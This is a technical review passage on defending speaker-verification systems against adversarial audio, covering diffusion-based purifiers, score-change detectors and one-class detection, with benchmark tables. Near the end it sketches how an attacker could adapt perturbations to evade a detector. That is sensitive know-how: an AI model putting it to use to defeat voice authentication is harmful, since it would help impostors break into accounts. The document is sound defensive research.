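A purifier starts from the incoming recording rather than from pure noise. It adds a few steps' worth of noise, then runs the same number of reverse steps. The added noise is meant to cover the perturbation, and the network, trained only to recover genuine speech, should then restore the voice without it.

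### AudioPure and the choice of noise level

In *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a diffusion-based purifier called AudioPure. It uses DiffWave, a model that Kong, Ping and colleagues (2020) designed to synthesise audio. Their version of DiffWave was trained on about nine hours of one-second recordings of spoken digits. The training data contained no adversarial examples, so AudioPure is attack-agnostic.

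The task was to recognise spoken digits. The table shows percentage accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack that accounted for the purifier. The standard deviations in the header follow from DiffWave's schedule.

| Budget | No steps | 1 step (0.010) | 2 steps (0.017) | 3 steps (0.024) | 5 steps (0.039) | 10 steps (0.074) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 3 | 94 | 90 | 89 | 84 | 67 |
| 0.004 | 0 | 76 | 89 | 86 | 83 | 66 |
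| 0.008 | 0 | 27 | 70 | 85 | 84 | 68 |
| 0.016 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 53 | 69 | 63 |

The best amount of noise rises with the attack's budget. Its standard deviation is five times the budget when the budget is smallest, and about two and a half times when it is largest. At ten steps the accuracy hardly depends on the budget, because by then the errors come mainly from the noise covering the speech.

A defence trained without any attacks can still depend on a guess about the attack. The designer doesn't need to know the attack algorithm, but choosing the number of diffusion steps amounts to choosing the perturbation size to defend against. One step gives 94% accuracy against the smallest perturbation budget and 0% against the largest.

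Wu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect purification to work. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of genuine recordings after noise up to time $t$, and $q_t$ the distribution of adversarial recordings after the same noise. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, can only shrink as $t$ grows:

$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)}{\partial t} \le 0.$$

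With enough noise, adversarial and genuine recordings look alike. But the proof doesn't depend on $q$ containing adversarial examples. If $p$ contains Alice's recordings and $q$ contains Bob's, their distributions also merge as the noise grows. The theorem therefore can't show that the perturbation stops mattering before the speaker's identity is lost. Only experiments can show that, and the answer depends on the task. AudioPure had 97% accuracy on unattacked digits after three steps. In speaker verification, Bai and colleagues found in 2026 that three steps raised the EER on genuine audio from 1.25% to 6.40%.

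### What the reverse steps contribute

The 2026 paper asks whether a purifier needs the reverse steps at all. Bai and colleagues ran AudioPure in front of ECAPA-TDNN, first in full and then with the forward noise alone. The attack was MI-FGSM with 50 steps, which raised the EER from 1.25% to 69.35% when nothing defended the system. EERs after purification, in per cent:

| Steps | Full, genuine | Full, attacked | Noise only, genuine | Noise only, attacked |
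|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90 | 3.85 | 2.80 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 4.35 | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.90 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 7.00 | 5.70 | 5.95 |

With one diffusion step, removing the whole reverse process changes the EER under attack by 0.20 percentage points, or about four trials in 2,000. Plain Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gave an EER of 3.80%.

This agreement is expected, because one forward step of AudioPure is effectively plain noise with a deviation of 0.01. AudioPure's schedule starts with a variance of $\beta_1$ = 0.0001; Kong and colleagues used 200 steps, with the variance rising evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. The first step therefore adds noise with a deviation of $\sqrt{0.0001}$ = 0.01 and multiplies the speech by $\sqrt{0.9999}$, or 0.99995, which is a negligible change. The gap between 4.05% and 3.80% is small enough to come from different random draws.

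Bai and colleagues conclude that the forward noise provides most of the robustness. That is true of AudioPure as they ran it, but their other measurements suggest that its reverse process did almost nothing, so it is a poor test of denoising in general. The signal-to-distortion ratio was 12.49 decibels for AudioPure's output and 12.42 for audio with only noise added. Both scored 1.44 on an automatic estimate of speech quality, on a scale that runs to about 4.5. If the network had removed much of the noise, AudioPure should have scored higher on both measures.

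One possible reason is the noise that the formula adds in the last reverse step. In both the DiffWave and AudioPure papers, the variance $\sigma_1^2$ of this noise equals $\beta_1$. A one-step purifier that follows the formula exactly therefore subtracts noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 and then adds fresh noise with the same standard deviation. Many diffusion programs leave out the random term in the last step, and the 2026 paper doesn't specify whether its program did.

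The network must also have denoised this speech badly. After two or three steps, the full process should leave less noise than the forward process alone, even with the extra term, yet its EERs on genuine audio were higher. The network had probably been trained only on one-second recordings of spoken digits, while the test recordings were interviews and other speech from YouTube. A network trained on speech more like the test recordings might do better.

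### Diffusion models trained on attacks

Bai, Zhang and Li (2023) introduced the first diffusion purifier for speaker verification, Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification (DAP). DAP also builds on DiffWave, but guides the network with a spectrogram as it rebuilds the waveform. They trained DAP on PGD examples, so it is not attack-agnostic.

Training the network for 80,000 iterations instead of 1,000 lowered the EER on genuine audio from 2.51% to 1.25% but raised the EER under PGD from 3.34% to 7.09%. It made little difference under BIM. The more accurate network probably copies more of the perturbation along with the voice, as the more detailed codecs do.

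Even in the 2023 results, DAP was hardly better than noise. On ECAPA-TDNN, plain noise of deviation 0.01 gave a lower EER than DAP in six of eight attack settings. On a second model, Fast-ResNet34, DAP gave the lower EER in all eight, but by at most about one percentage point. DAP's clear advantage was the sound quality of its output. In a test of 50 purified samples, five listeners heard no difference from the original in 52% of cases, slight noise in 36% and significant noise in 12%.

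DAP did much worse in 2026, when the newer paper's team trained it on their own adversarial examples. Its EER under 50-step MI-FGSM was 28.15%. Averaged over attacks of 10, 50 and 200 steps, its EER ranged from 12.88% under $\ell_\infty$ PGD to 19.25% under MI-FGSM. AudioPure, which was not trained on adversarial examples, averaged about 3.5%.

The two differ in more than their training data. The 2026 paper describes DAP as running the reverse process directly on the attacked recording, without adding noise first, whereas the 2023 paper describes a forward noising step. If the 2026 description matches what the team tested, DAP's poor result is more evidence that the noise matters most. The spectrogram may also do harm, since it carries traces of the perturbation from the attacked recording into the output.

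Later versions changed what the model works on or what guides it. Two-stage diffusion-based purification cleans a compressed spectrogram, which is faster than cleaning the waveform, but it then needs a vocoder, which lowers audio quality. Textual-driven adversarial purification adds the text of the speech as a guide. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined text guidance with masking in *MDD*, so the model has to fill in hidden parts of the spectrogram. They designed it mainly as a detector, and as a purifier it left an EER of 18.00% under 50-step $\ell_2$ PGD, compared with 3.35% for plain noise of deviation 0.01.

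### Learning which noise to add

If the noise does the work, a designer can drop the reverse process and try to find better noise. The 2026 paper proposes to learn it, with a network called the Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor (PnP). The name refers to noise that makes a task easier rather than harder. In the main version, PnP-Diff, the purified recording is

$$\hat{x} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; v(x,t),$$

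which is the forward diffusion formula with $v$ in place of Gaussian noise. The new noise mixes a part $u$ that the network predicts from the recording with ordinary Gaussian noise $z$:

$$v = \lambda\,\frac{u}{\|u\|_2} + \sqrt{1-\lambda^2}\; z, \qquad \lambda = 0.7.$$

The learned part can avoid disturbing the features that identify the speaker, while the Gaussian part keeps the result random. Read literally, the formula makes the learned part negligible, because $u/\|u\|_2$ has length 1 and Gaussian noise over 64,000 samples has a length of about 250. But the paper's signal-to-distortion ratios suggest that the program gives the two parts similar power.

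To train the network, the team generated an adversarial version $x'$ of each genuine recording $x$, purified both, and scored them against the original with a fixed ECAPA-TDNN model. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \phi\big(S(x,\hat{x})\big) + \phi\big(S(x,\hat{x}')\big) + \gamma\big(\|v(x)\|_2^2 + \|v(x')\|_2^2\big), \qquad \phi(s) = \max(0,\, m - s),$$

with a target score $m$ of 0.9 for PnP-Diff. If the purified genuine recording scores 0.95 and the purified adversarial one 0.60, the first term is zero and the second is 0.30, so training concentrates on the attack. The last term discourages loud noise.

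PnP-Diff is not attack-agnostic, because it was trained on 50-step $\ell_2$ PGD attacks against ECAPA-TDNN. One of the main tests uses the same attack on the same model, and the other two white-box tests use similar attacks, $\ell_\infty$ PGD and MI-FGSM.

### Comparing the purifiers on ECAPA-TDNN

Bai and colleagues compared these methods on 2,000 target and 2,000 non-target trials. The white-box attackers did not account for the purifier. When attackers do account for it, plain noise loses far more of its protection than AudioPure or PnP-Diff. In the table, "PnP-Diff, 2 steps" uses the noise level of the second diffusion step, and PnP-Gaussian adds the predicted noise to the recording. The $\ell_2$ PGD column averages over attacks of 10, 50 and 200 steps. The last column shows seconds of computation per second of audio on a data-centre graphics card, including the time to run the verification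 model.

| Purifier | Trained on attacks | EER, genuine audio | EER, MI-FGSM, 50 steps | EER, PGD, $\ell_2$ | FAKEBOB success | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.25 | 69.35 | 63.67 | 76.60 | – |
| Noise, 0.005 | No | 2.20 | 4.75 | 3.48 | 4.07 | 0.006 |
| Noise, 0.01 | No | 2.95 | 3.80 | 3.40 | 3.13 | 0.006 |
| Noise, 0.02 | No | 4.35 | 5.30 | 5.00 | 2.53 | 0.006 |
| AudioPure | No | 2.90 | 3.85 | 3.48 | 2.87 | 0.050 |
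| DAP | Yes | 1.65 | 28.15 | 17.72 | 6.40 | 0.072 |
| PnP-Gaussian | Yes | 4.30 | 6.70 | 5.75 | 3.07 | 0.014 |
| PnP-Diff | Yes | 1.75 | 4.45 | 3.25 | 3.40 | 0.014 |
| PnP-Diff, 2 steps | Yes | 2.40 | 4.10 | 3.42 | 2.40 | 0.014 |

AudioPure, PnP-Diff and noise of 0.01 are about equally good at stopping these attacks, since sampling error on an EER of 4% is roughly 0.4 percentage points here. PnP-Diff's advantage is on genuine audio, where its EER is 1.75%, compared with 2.95% for noise of 0.01. Halving the plain noise lowers that EER to 2.20% without any training. This is a little under half of the way from 2.95% to 1.25%, while PnP-Diff gets about 70% of the way.

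Training on attack examples does not seem to be the most important factor in how well a purifier works. Two of the best methods in the table used no attack examples in training, and two of the four that did use them had the worst results under white-box attack. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues fine-tuned AudioPure on adversarial recordings, accuracy on digits stayed at 89% under ten-step PGD and fell from 84% to 82% under 70-step PGD.

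FAKEBOB is a better test of transfer for PnP, because it uses only scores and PnP did not train on it. The attack used a larger budget than the others, about 0.005 of full scale if the unit is a 16-bit step. PnP-Diff cut its success rate from 76.60% to 3.40%, and the two-step version cut it to 2.40%. But plain noise of 0.01 cut it to 3.13%, so the learned part of the noise may not be responsible for the reduction. The measure also favors noise, because it counts false acceptances at a fixed threshold and the voting results suggest that noise lowers everyone's score. Bai and colleagues do not specify whether FAKEBOB's queries went through the purifier, as they would in an attack on a deployed service.

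PnP-Diff also works on verification models that played no part in its training. Under 50-step MI-FGSM attacks made separately for each model, the EERs in per cent were:

| Model | Genuine, no purifier | Genuine, PnP-Diff | Attacked, no purifier | Attacked, PnP-Diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 1.25 | 1.75 | 69.35 | 4.45 |
| CAM++ | 0.85 | 1.20 | 65.20 | 2.90 |
| ResNet | 0.70 | 1.00 | 69.95 | 0.70 |
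| SimAMResNet | 0.20 | 0.35 | 57.45 | 0.70 |

An operator could therefore train one predictor and keep it when the verification model changes. For the two largest models, ResNet and SimAMResNet, purification removes nearly all of the attack's effect. The paper gives no results for plain noise on these models, so it is unclear how much of this is due to the trained predictor and how much to the models' own tolerance of noise.

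One possible way to handle an unknown budget is to choose the noise level separately for each recording. Bai and colleagues tried sample-specific noise injection, a method from image research that estimates how far a recording lies from genuine speech and adds noise to match. It did not improve AudioPure, whose EERs were 3.6% to 3.9% under white-box attack. There was little room for improvement in this test, since no white-box attack exceeded a budget that one step already handled well.

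### Errors on genuine audio, delay and speech quality

Noise of 0.01 raises the EER on genuine audio from 1.25% to 2.95%. By the same rough calculation as for the codecs, the break-even point under MI-FGSM is about 110 genuine trials per attack for PnP-Diff, 100 for DAP, 58 for noise of 0.005, and 33 for both AudioPure and noise of 0.01. DAP comes second, although it stops far fewer attacks, because it adds so few errors on genuine trials. At one attack per thousand calls, each of these purifiers would add more errors than it prevents.

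Delay is a minor objection to most of these defenses. For a four-second recording, AudioPure and the verification model together take about 0.2 seconds, while adding plain noise and running the same model takes about 0.02 seconds. Few callers would notice the difference, though it could matter on a phone without a fast processor. Averaging over ten noisy copies would take about as long as AudioPure if the system scored them one after another. Only the sample-specific version of AudioPure is too slow for live use, because it needs 1.085 seconds of computation per second of audio.

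The methods differ most in speech quality. On the scale that runs to about 4.5, attacked recordings scored 3.78 before purification, 1.44 after adding noise of 0.01, and 1.61 after PnP-Diff. To restore quality, Bai and colleagues followed PnP-Diff with a diffusion model trained to remove PnP's own noise. Quality rose to 3.59, but the EER also rose, from 1.75% to 2.35% on genuine audio and from 4.45% to 5.45% under MI-FGSM. Using AudioPure's denoiser in its place changed almost nothing. Bai and colleagues attribute this to its training on Gaussian rather than learned noise, but the same denoiser had done no better at removing Gaussian noise.

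Better sound is of little use to an operator who only wants a verification score. The system can compute the embedding from the purified copy, discard that copy and keep the original for anyone who needs to hear it. A speech recogniser that handles the caller's request can also use the original. Even on attacked recordings, the recogniser made fewer errors on the unpurified audio (4.69% of words) than on any purified version (5.80% at best). It would have to use the purified copy only if the attacker had also targeted the recogniser.

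Quality does matter when someone wants to use the purified recording itself. *De-AntiFake* (2025) studied such a case in voice cloning, which generates speech in a particular person's voice. Some people add perturbations to their own recordings to stop others from cloning their voice, and someone who wants to clone it can use a purifier to remove them. The purifiers got past this protection but also systematically shifted the recordings' embeddings, which made the cloned voice less accurate.

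## Detecting attacks by how far processing moves the score

A purifier can also serve as a detector. The system scores the incoming recording, purifies it, scores the purified copy and compares the two scores. If they differ a lot, the system rejects the recording as adversarial. Otherwise it bases its decision on the original score, so purification doesn't affect the scores of genuine callers who pass the check.

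### The procedure and why it works

Let $s$ be the score of the recording as it arrives and $s'$ its score after processing. The detector computes

$$d = |s - s'|$$

and flags the recording if $d$ exceeds a detection threshold. To choose that threshold, the operator runs genuine recordings through the same procedure and picks the value that a tolerable share of them exceed, say 1%. That share is the false alarm rate. No adversarial examples are necessary at any point, provided the purifier itself did not need them.

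Suppose that processing moves the scores of 99% of genuine recordings by less than 0.05, and that this value is used as the detection threshold. An attack has raised an impostor's score from 0.10 to 0.74, and processing lowers it to 0.50. The score is still above the verification threshold of 0.40, so the system would accept the impostor if it relied on purification alone. But the score moved by 0.24, nearly five times the detection threshold, so the system can detect the attack.

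In *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders*, Wu, Hsu and colleagues (2021) show how large this difference can be. They rebuilt each recording with Parallel WaveGAN, the vocoder that had proved a poor purifier for verification. Under BIM with a budget of 20, the EER after rebuilding was still 87.58%, but checking the change in score caught 98.92% of the same attacks at a 1% false alarm rate.

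Processing moves adversarial scores more than genuine ones because almost any disturbance, including random noise, spoils part of the perturbation's match with the model's gradients. A genuine score depends on features of the voice that survive a good deal of processing. The detector therefore responds to how easily a score changes, not to noise itself. When Wu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to genuine recordings, the vocoder detector flagged 0.97% of them, about the same as without the noise.

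### Ten scores from nine reformers

The reformers, the small networks that learned to fill gaps in speech, gave an early version of this detector. Wu and colleagues scored each recording with zero to nine reformers in front of the verification system and summarised the ten scores by a statistical moment:

$$m_k = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{n=0}^{9}(s_n - \bar{s})^k, \qquad t_k = |m_k|,$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the mean of the ten. The detector flags a recording if $t_k$ is large. With $k=2$ this is the variance. A higher $k$ gives more weight to scores far from the mean, and an odd $k$ lets deviations above and below the mean cancel.

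The odd moments worked better than the even ones. For BIM on the r-vector system, the detection EER was 25.7% with the second moment, 21.0% with the third, 23.3% with the fourth and 21.2% with the fifth. This is probably because the scores of genuine and attacked recordings drop in different patterns. For example, an attacked recording might score 0.70 initially and 0.20 after each of the next nine passes, giving a variance of 0.0225 and a third moment of 0.009. A genuine recording whose score falls evenly from 0.70 to 0.23, as each reformer blurs the voice a little more, has the same variance but a third moment of zero.

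Wu and colleagues used the fifth moment for their main results. The rates below are percentages, and the joint rates are for equal numbers of genuine and adversarial trials.

| System | Attack | Detection EER | Joint false acceptance, without → with detector | False rejection, without → with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r-vector | BIM | 21.2 | 39.08 → 10.01 | 8.87 → 24.24 |
| r-vector | FGSM | 29.4 | 37.19 → 12.68 | 8.87 → 30.95 |
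| r-vector | JSMA | 13.8 | 39.60 → 8.91 | 8.87 → 18.18 |
| x-vector | BIM | 16.9 | 31.21 → 9.17 | 6.71 → 11.26 |
| x-vector | FGSM | 22.4 | 30.36 → 10.53 | 6.71 → 13.42 |
| x-vector | JSMA | 20.4 | 31.27 → 10.01 | 6.71 → 12.12 |

The detector works to some extent against all three algorithms, including JSMA, which a detector trained on BIM missed completely. But it rejects far too many true speakers on the r-vector system, where false rejection under BIM nearly triples. Wu and colleagues argue that the drop in false acceptance justifies this, because a bank loses more from a break-in than from a rejected customer. Their argument is more persuasive when half the trials are attacks, as here, than when hardly any are. They also seem to have used the equal-error threshold, which an operator could not find without adversarial examples.

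Some false alarms do no harm. For the x-vector system, at a detection EER of 16.9%, the detector flags about 17% of trials that were not attacked, yet false rejection rises by less than five percentage points. At least two thirds of the false alarms must therefore have fallen on ordinary impostors, whom the system should reject anyway.

### A faithful copy matters more than a clean one

Later detectors are much more accurate, mainly because their processing barely changes genuine scores. The operator can therefore set a low detection threshold and catch an attack even when processing removes only part of the score increase it produced.

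*Scalable Ensemble-Based Detection Method Against Adversarial Attacks for Speaker Verification* (Wu, Kuo and colleagues, 2023) compared thirteen kinds of processing on one x-vector-style system with an EER of 2.88%. Chen and colleagues later added neural codecs under the same conditions. The table gives the percentage of BIM attacks caught at a budget of 15.

| Processing | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 0.1% false alarms |
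|---|---|---|
| DAC codec | 99.32 | 98.29 |
| Parallel WaveGAN vocoder | 97.51 | 94.07 |
| Gaussian noise, 25 dB | 97.16 | 92.92 |
| EnCodec codec | 95.90 | 90.71 |
| HiFi-GAN vocoder | 94.48 | 79.42 |
| Quantisation, finer of two settings | 67.40 | 14.44 |
| Median filter | 64.28 | 17.19 |
| Demucs, a speech denoiser | 44.84 | 19.11 |
| Mean filter | 27.14 | 5.07 |
| Vocoders, EnCodec and three noise levels combined | 98.63 | 97.13 |

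The mean filter removed nearly all of a BIM perturbation as a purifier for the r-vector system, but it is almost useless for detection. It damages genuine speech so badly that genuine scores move about as much as adversarial ones. Adding plain noise, which requires no training, detects attacks almost as well as the best vocoder.

For the same reason, codecs rank differently as detectors than as purifiers. DAC removed less of the perturbation than SpeechTokenizer or AcademiCodec, but it detected more attacks. At a BIM budget of 10 and a 1% false alarm rate, DAC detected 97.90% of attacks, SpeechTokenizer 86.74%, and three versions of AcademiCodec about 71–74%. With DAC, score changes cluster near zero for genuine recordings and peak at around 0.3 for adversarial ones.

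How well a codec detects attacks depends heavily on its settings. In the same comparison, EnCodec at 1.5 kilobits per second caught only 31.83% of attacks, although Wu, Kuo and colleagues had found it quite effective. The smaller budget explains part of that gap, but most of it probably comes from the very low bit rate, which removes too much of the voice.

A vocoder's training data also affects how many attacks it catches, mostly when the attacks are faint. Wu, Hsu and colleagues trained a second copy of their vocoder on a different collection, with more than 600 speakers of six languages. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 97.96% of attacks with a budget of 20, almost as many as the copy trained on VoxCeleb1. With a budget of 5, it caught 70.15%, while the VoxCeleb1 copy caught 81.60%. The older Griffin–Lim algorithm, which reconstructs phase iteratively without training, caught about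 56% at that budget.

The combined detector in the last row of the table processes each recording in six ways and measures how much each one changes the score. Wu and colleagues fit a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a sum of bell-shaped clusters, to the six score changes from each genuine recording. The detector flags a recording if its score changes have a low probability under the fitted model. This can catch a recording whose score changes are each only slightly unusual but rarely occur together in genuine speech. The combined detector catches about one percentage point more attacks than the best of the six methods alone at a 1% false alarm rate, and about nine points more at 0.01%, where it catches 95.15% of attacks. DAC alone beats the combined detector at both false alarm rates in the table.

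### Learning what to leave out

These processors were good at rebuilding speech, which the detector used, but none had learned to tell genuine scores from adversarial ones. Chen and colleagues instead trained the processing for detection, in a system called the learnable mask detector (LMD). A network takes the recording's spectrogram and produces a mask $M$, a grid of numbers that multiplies the spectrogram entry by entry, so a zero erases an entry and a one keeps it. The detector then converts the result back into a waveform and scores it.

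Training uses genuine speech only and minimises

$$\|M\|_1 + \lambda_s \max(0,\, |s-s'| - 0.05) + \lambda_b \|M \odot (1-M)\|_2^2 .$$

The first term rewards the network for erasing as much as possible. The middle term penalises it only when the score of a genuine recording moves by more than 0.05. The last term, in which $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, is zero when every entry of the mask is 0 or 1. A large $\lambda_b$ therefore gives a nearly binary mask, while $\lambda_b = 0$ gives a soft one. The trained network mostly erases quiet parts of the spectrogram, which hold little information about the speaker but contain part of the perturbation.

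Because the loss contains the verification score, an operator who changes the verification model would probably need to train a new mask. With a random mask, before training, the detection EER was already about 16% on BIM attacks of mixed strength, and training lowered it to between 5% and 8%.

These are detection EERs, in per cent, for white-box attacks on ECAPA-TDNN. Chen and colleagues added white noise to the genuine recordings until they were as noisy as the attacked ones. The margin of the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack is how far past the verification threshold the attacker tries to push the score.

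| Attack | Vocoder | LMD, binary mask | LMD, soft mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, 5 steps | 11.50 | 16.10 | 7.70 |
| BIM, 50 steps | 1.30 | 0.80 | 4.10 |
| BIM, 200 steps | 2.00 | 1.20 | 6.70 |
| PGD $\ell_2$, 5 steps | 12.50 | 15.90 | 7.90 |
| PGD $\ell_2$, 50 steps | 1.10 | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| CW, margin 0 | 11.60 | 14.50 | 9.10 |
| CW, margin 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.10 |

The CW results are the best argument for detecting attacks this way. Detectors trained on other attacks had the most trouble with CW, whose faint perturbations leave little trace in the audio. A score-change detector measures how far processing moves the score, so it doesn't need those traces. With a margin of 0.5, CW raises the score a lot, and the vocoder and the binary mask separate it from genuine speech almost perfectly, however faint the perturbation.

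### The Mask Diffusion Detector

The Mask Diffusion Detector (MDD), which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2025, hides part of the recording and rebuilds it with a diffusion model. It works on a spectrogram $x_0$ and blanks out random square patches, 16 entries on a side, to give a masked copy $x_m$. The forward process then moves the spectrogram towards this masked copy with some noise added, rather than towards pure noise:

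$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,(x_m + 0.1\,\epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise. The reverse process fills in the patches and removes the noise. It has the words as a guide, because a speech recogniser first transcribes the recording. A vocoder turns the result into audio, and the system compares the scores as before.

Bai and colleagues trained MDD on genuine audiobook speech and tested it on 1,000 genuine recordings and 1,000 50-step $\ell_2$ PGD attacks on ECAPA-TDNN. With 10% of the spectrogram masked, MDD detected 98.0% of attacks at a 10% false alarm rate and 96.9% at 5%. Without masking, it detected 96.2% and 95.0%, so the noise, the rebuilding and the vocoder account for most of the detection. Masking half the spectrogram lowered the detection rates to 80.4% and 76.3%.

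Even a fully masked version, which erases the voice, caught 55.4% of attacks at a 10% false alarm rate. This is probably because $s'$ no longer depends on who is speaking, so $d$ is large whenever the original score is unusually high, and PGD produces unusually high scores.

MDD beat every method that Bai and colleagues compared it with, but the comparison favoured MDD. The researchers retrained three neural codecs under the same conditions as MDD, and the best, DAC, then caught only 74.7% of attacks at a 10% false alarm rate. The retrained codecs reproduced voices so poorly that passing genuine audio through them raised the verification EER from 1.4% to between 33.0% and 51.4%, where 50% is guessing. MDD, by contrast, used a vocoder, a speech recogniser and a text model that others had already trained on large datasets.

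The ready-made codecs do better. In 2026, Bai and colleagues tested several purifiers as detectors against a 50-step $\ell_2$ PGD attack, with thresholds set on genuine trials for a 1% false alarm rate. SpeechTokenizer caught 95.95% of attacks, AudioPure 94.75% and plain noise of deviation 0.01 94.55%, and they report 94.10% for MDD. PnP-Diff, which uses learned noise, was best at 96.60%, but it beat plain noise by only about two percentage points despite having trained on this attack.

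### How many alarms are real

A detector that catches 96.6% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of genuine recordings sounds close to solving the problem. Whether it does depends on how rare attacks are. If a fraction $\pi$ of attempts are attacks, $D$ is the detection rate and $F$ the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}.$$

If one in 10,000 attempts on a service is an attack, a million attempts include 100 attacks, and the detector catches about 97 of them. It also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 genuine attempts, so only about 1% of its alarms are attacks.

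The share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false alarm rate, and would hardly change if the detection rate rose to 100%. With the six-way combination, about 9% of alarms would be real at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and about 49% at 0.01%, where it still caught 95.15% of attacks. The 95.15% figure is uncertain because VoxCeleb1's standard list has 37,720 genuine trials, so at a rate of 0.01% about four of them determine the threshold. A real service also has different microphones and phone lines from VoxCeleb1's YouTube interviews, so the operator would have to set the threshold again on its own recordings.

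Detectors still do much better than purifiers when attacks are rare. The combined detector cut false acceptance under attack from about 95% to 0.78%, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Even if every false alarm rejected a true speaker, the detector would prevent more errors than it caused as long as there were no more than about 940 genuine trials per attack. For the purifiers, that limit was roughly 110 or lower. Purifiers have no setting that would leave 99.9% of genuine callers unaffected.

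If the system responds to an alarm by asking for a second recording or a password, a false alarm is only a minor inconvenience. But if it just lets the caller try again, it also gives an attacker another chance. With a 3.4% chance of escaping detection each time, an attacker would have an even chance of getting at least one recording past the detector in 20 tries, if the attempts were independent.

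### Weak attacks and very strong ones

All of these detectors do worse when the attack shifts the score less, because processing then has less of a shift to undo. At 1% false alarms, the vocoder of Wu, Hsu and colleagues caught 98.92% of BIM attacks with a budget of 20 but 81.60% with a budget of 5. DAC's detection rate fell from 99.32% at a budget of 15 to 90.97% at 5.

Many of the missed attacks are harmless because they don't change the verifier's decision. When Chen and colleagues excluded attacks that had failed to change ECAPA-TDNN's decision, the vocoder's detection EER for ten-step BIM fell from 4.30% to 2.48%, and the binary mask's fell from 6.70% to 2.31%. With the six-way combination at a 1% false alarm rate, fewer than a third of the missed attacks had caused a wrong decision.

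Attacks that need only a small gain in score remain worrying. If the threshold is 0.40, an impostor who starts at 0.10 has to gain 0.30, but one with a voice similar to the target's who starts at 0.36 has to gain only 0.04, which is less than processing may move a genuine score. Such an attacker could stop as soon as the system accepts the audio, as CW does with a margin of 0.

Detection can also fail when a perturbation is too strong for processing to remove. Wu, Hsu and colleagues found that a detector using a Gaussian filter caught 68.57% of attacks at a budget of 5 but only 34.54% at 20, with 5% false alarms. The effect is milder with LMD's soft mask, whose detection EER under BIM falls from 7.70% at 5 steps to 3.00% at 20, then rises to 6.70% at 200. When that mask was used to purify audio attacked with 200 steps, the verification EER was still 97.60%, so most of the attack had survived.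 The 2021 observation by Wu and colleagues that more effective attacks are easier to detect is therefore only a rough rule. Even in their own results on the x-vector system, JSMA did less damage than FGSM but had a lower detection EER with the fifth moment.

### Attacks made on another model

Chen and colleagues also tested transfer attacks between ECAPA-TDNN and Fast-ResNet34 in both directions. Every detector performed close to chance, with detection EERs from 36% to 57%. Most of the same detectors had EERs below 5% against strong white-box attacks.

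Detection was poor partly because most transferred attacks failed. At most 23% succeeded, and if a perturbation doesn't affect the score, disrupting it won't move the score much. But detection remained poor when Chen and colleagues kept only the successful attacks. For 20-step BIM transferred to ECAPA-TDNN, the detection EER was 42% for the vocoder, 32% for the binary mask and 22% for the soft mask. They explain that successful transfers only just cross the verification threshold, so the score doesn't have far to fall. A perturbation that works on two models may also depend less on the quirks of either, and so withstand processing better.

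This is a serious gap in a defence meant for unknown attacks, because outsiders are more likely to have a surrogate model than the model itself. Wang and colleagues study over-the-air attacks, which are played through a loudspeaker into a microphone. These may be hard to detect for a similar reason: the perturbation has to survive the distortion from playback and recording before the detector adds more.

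### Keeping the score steady on purpose

An attacker who knows about the detector can try to raise both scores. Chen and colleagues tested part of this with an attacker that computed gradients through the processing step to raise $s'$, the score after processing, on ECAPA-TDNN. With 50-step BIM against LMD's binary mask, 82.8% of attacks succeeded on the processed copy but only 3.5% on the original recording, and the detection EER was 1.70%. Against the vocoder, 83.7% succeeded on the processed copy and 69.2% on the original, and the detection EER rose to 12.50%, from 1.30% for an attacker unaware of the detector.

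Chen and colleagues conclude that an attacker can fool the original system or the masked one, but not both at once. Their test does not establish that, because their attacker never tried to do both. Raising $s'$ alone is a poor strategy against a system that decides on $s$. A more sensible attacker would maximise something like

$$S(x_e, x+\delta) \;-\; c\,\max\big(0,\; |S(x_e, x+\delta) - S(x_e, R(x+\delta))| - \tau_{\text{det}}\big),$$

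where $R$ is the processing, $\tau_{\text{det}}$ the detection threshold and $c$ the weight on staying below it. This attacker pays nothing for a change in score that the detector would tolerate. The vocoder figures suggest that such perturbations are not hard to find, since more than two thirds of those aimed at one score raised the other without trying.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) report in *FraudWhistler* that the accuracy of a detector for speaker recognition fell from 98.7% to 84% in the worst case when an attacker adapted to it. This raised the error rate about twelvefold.

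## Detecting attacks with a model of genuine speech alone

Score-change detectors do badly against attacks computed on a different verification model. One-class classification does not need the verification score. The defender trains a model on genuine speech, without adversarial examples, and flags any new recording that lies too far from that speech. Most of the problems with this approach arise because recordings that nobody has tampered with can also differ from the training speech.

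### A sphere around genuine speech

A network $\phi$ turns each recording into a vector of features. Training looks for a small sphere, with centre $c$ and radius $R$, around the vectors of $n$ genuine recordings. Wang and colleagues, in their 2025 work on over-the-air attacks, write the objective as

$$\min_{R,\,c}\; R^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\; \|\phi(x_i)-c\|^2 - R^2\big).$$

The first term keeps the sphere small, and the second penalises genuine recordings that fall outside it. The network trains while the sphere is being fitted, so it learns features that bring genuine recordings close together. For a new recording $x$, the detector computes $d(x) = \|\phi(x)-c\|$ and flags it if $d(x) > R$. The method follows *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018), which tested it on images, including adversarial examples of stop signs.

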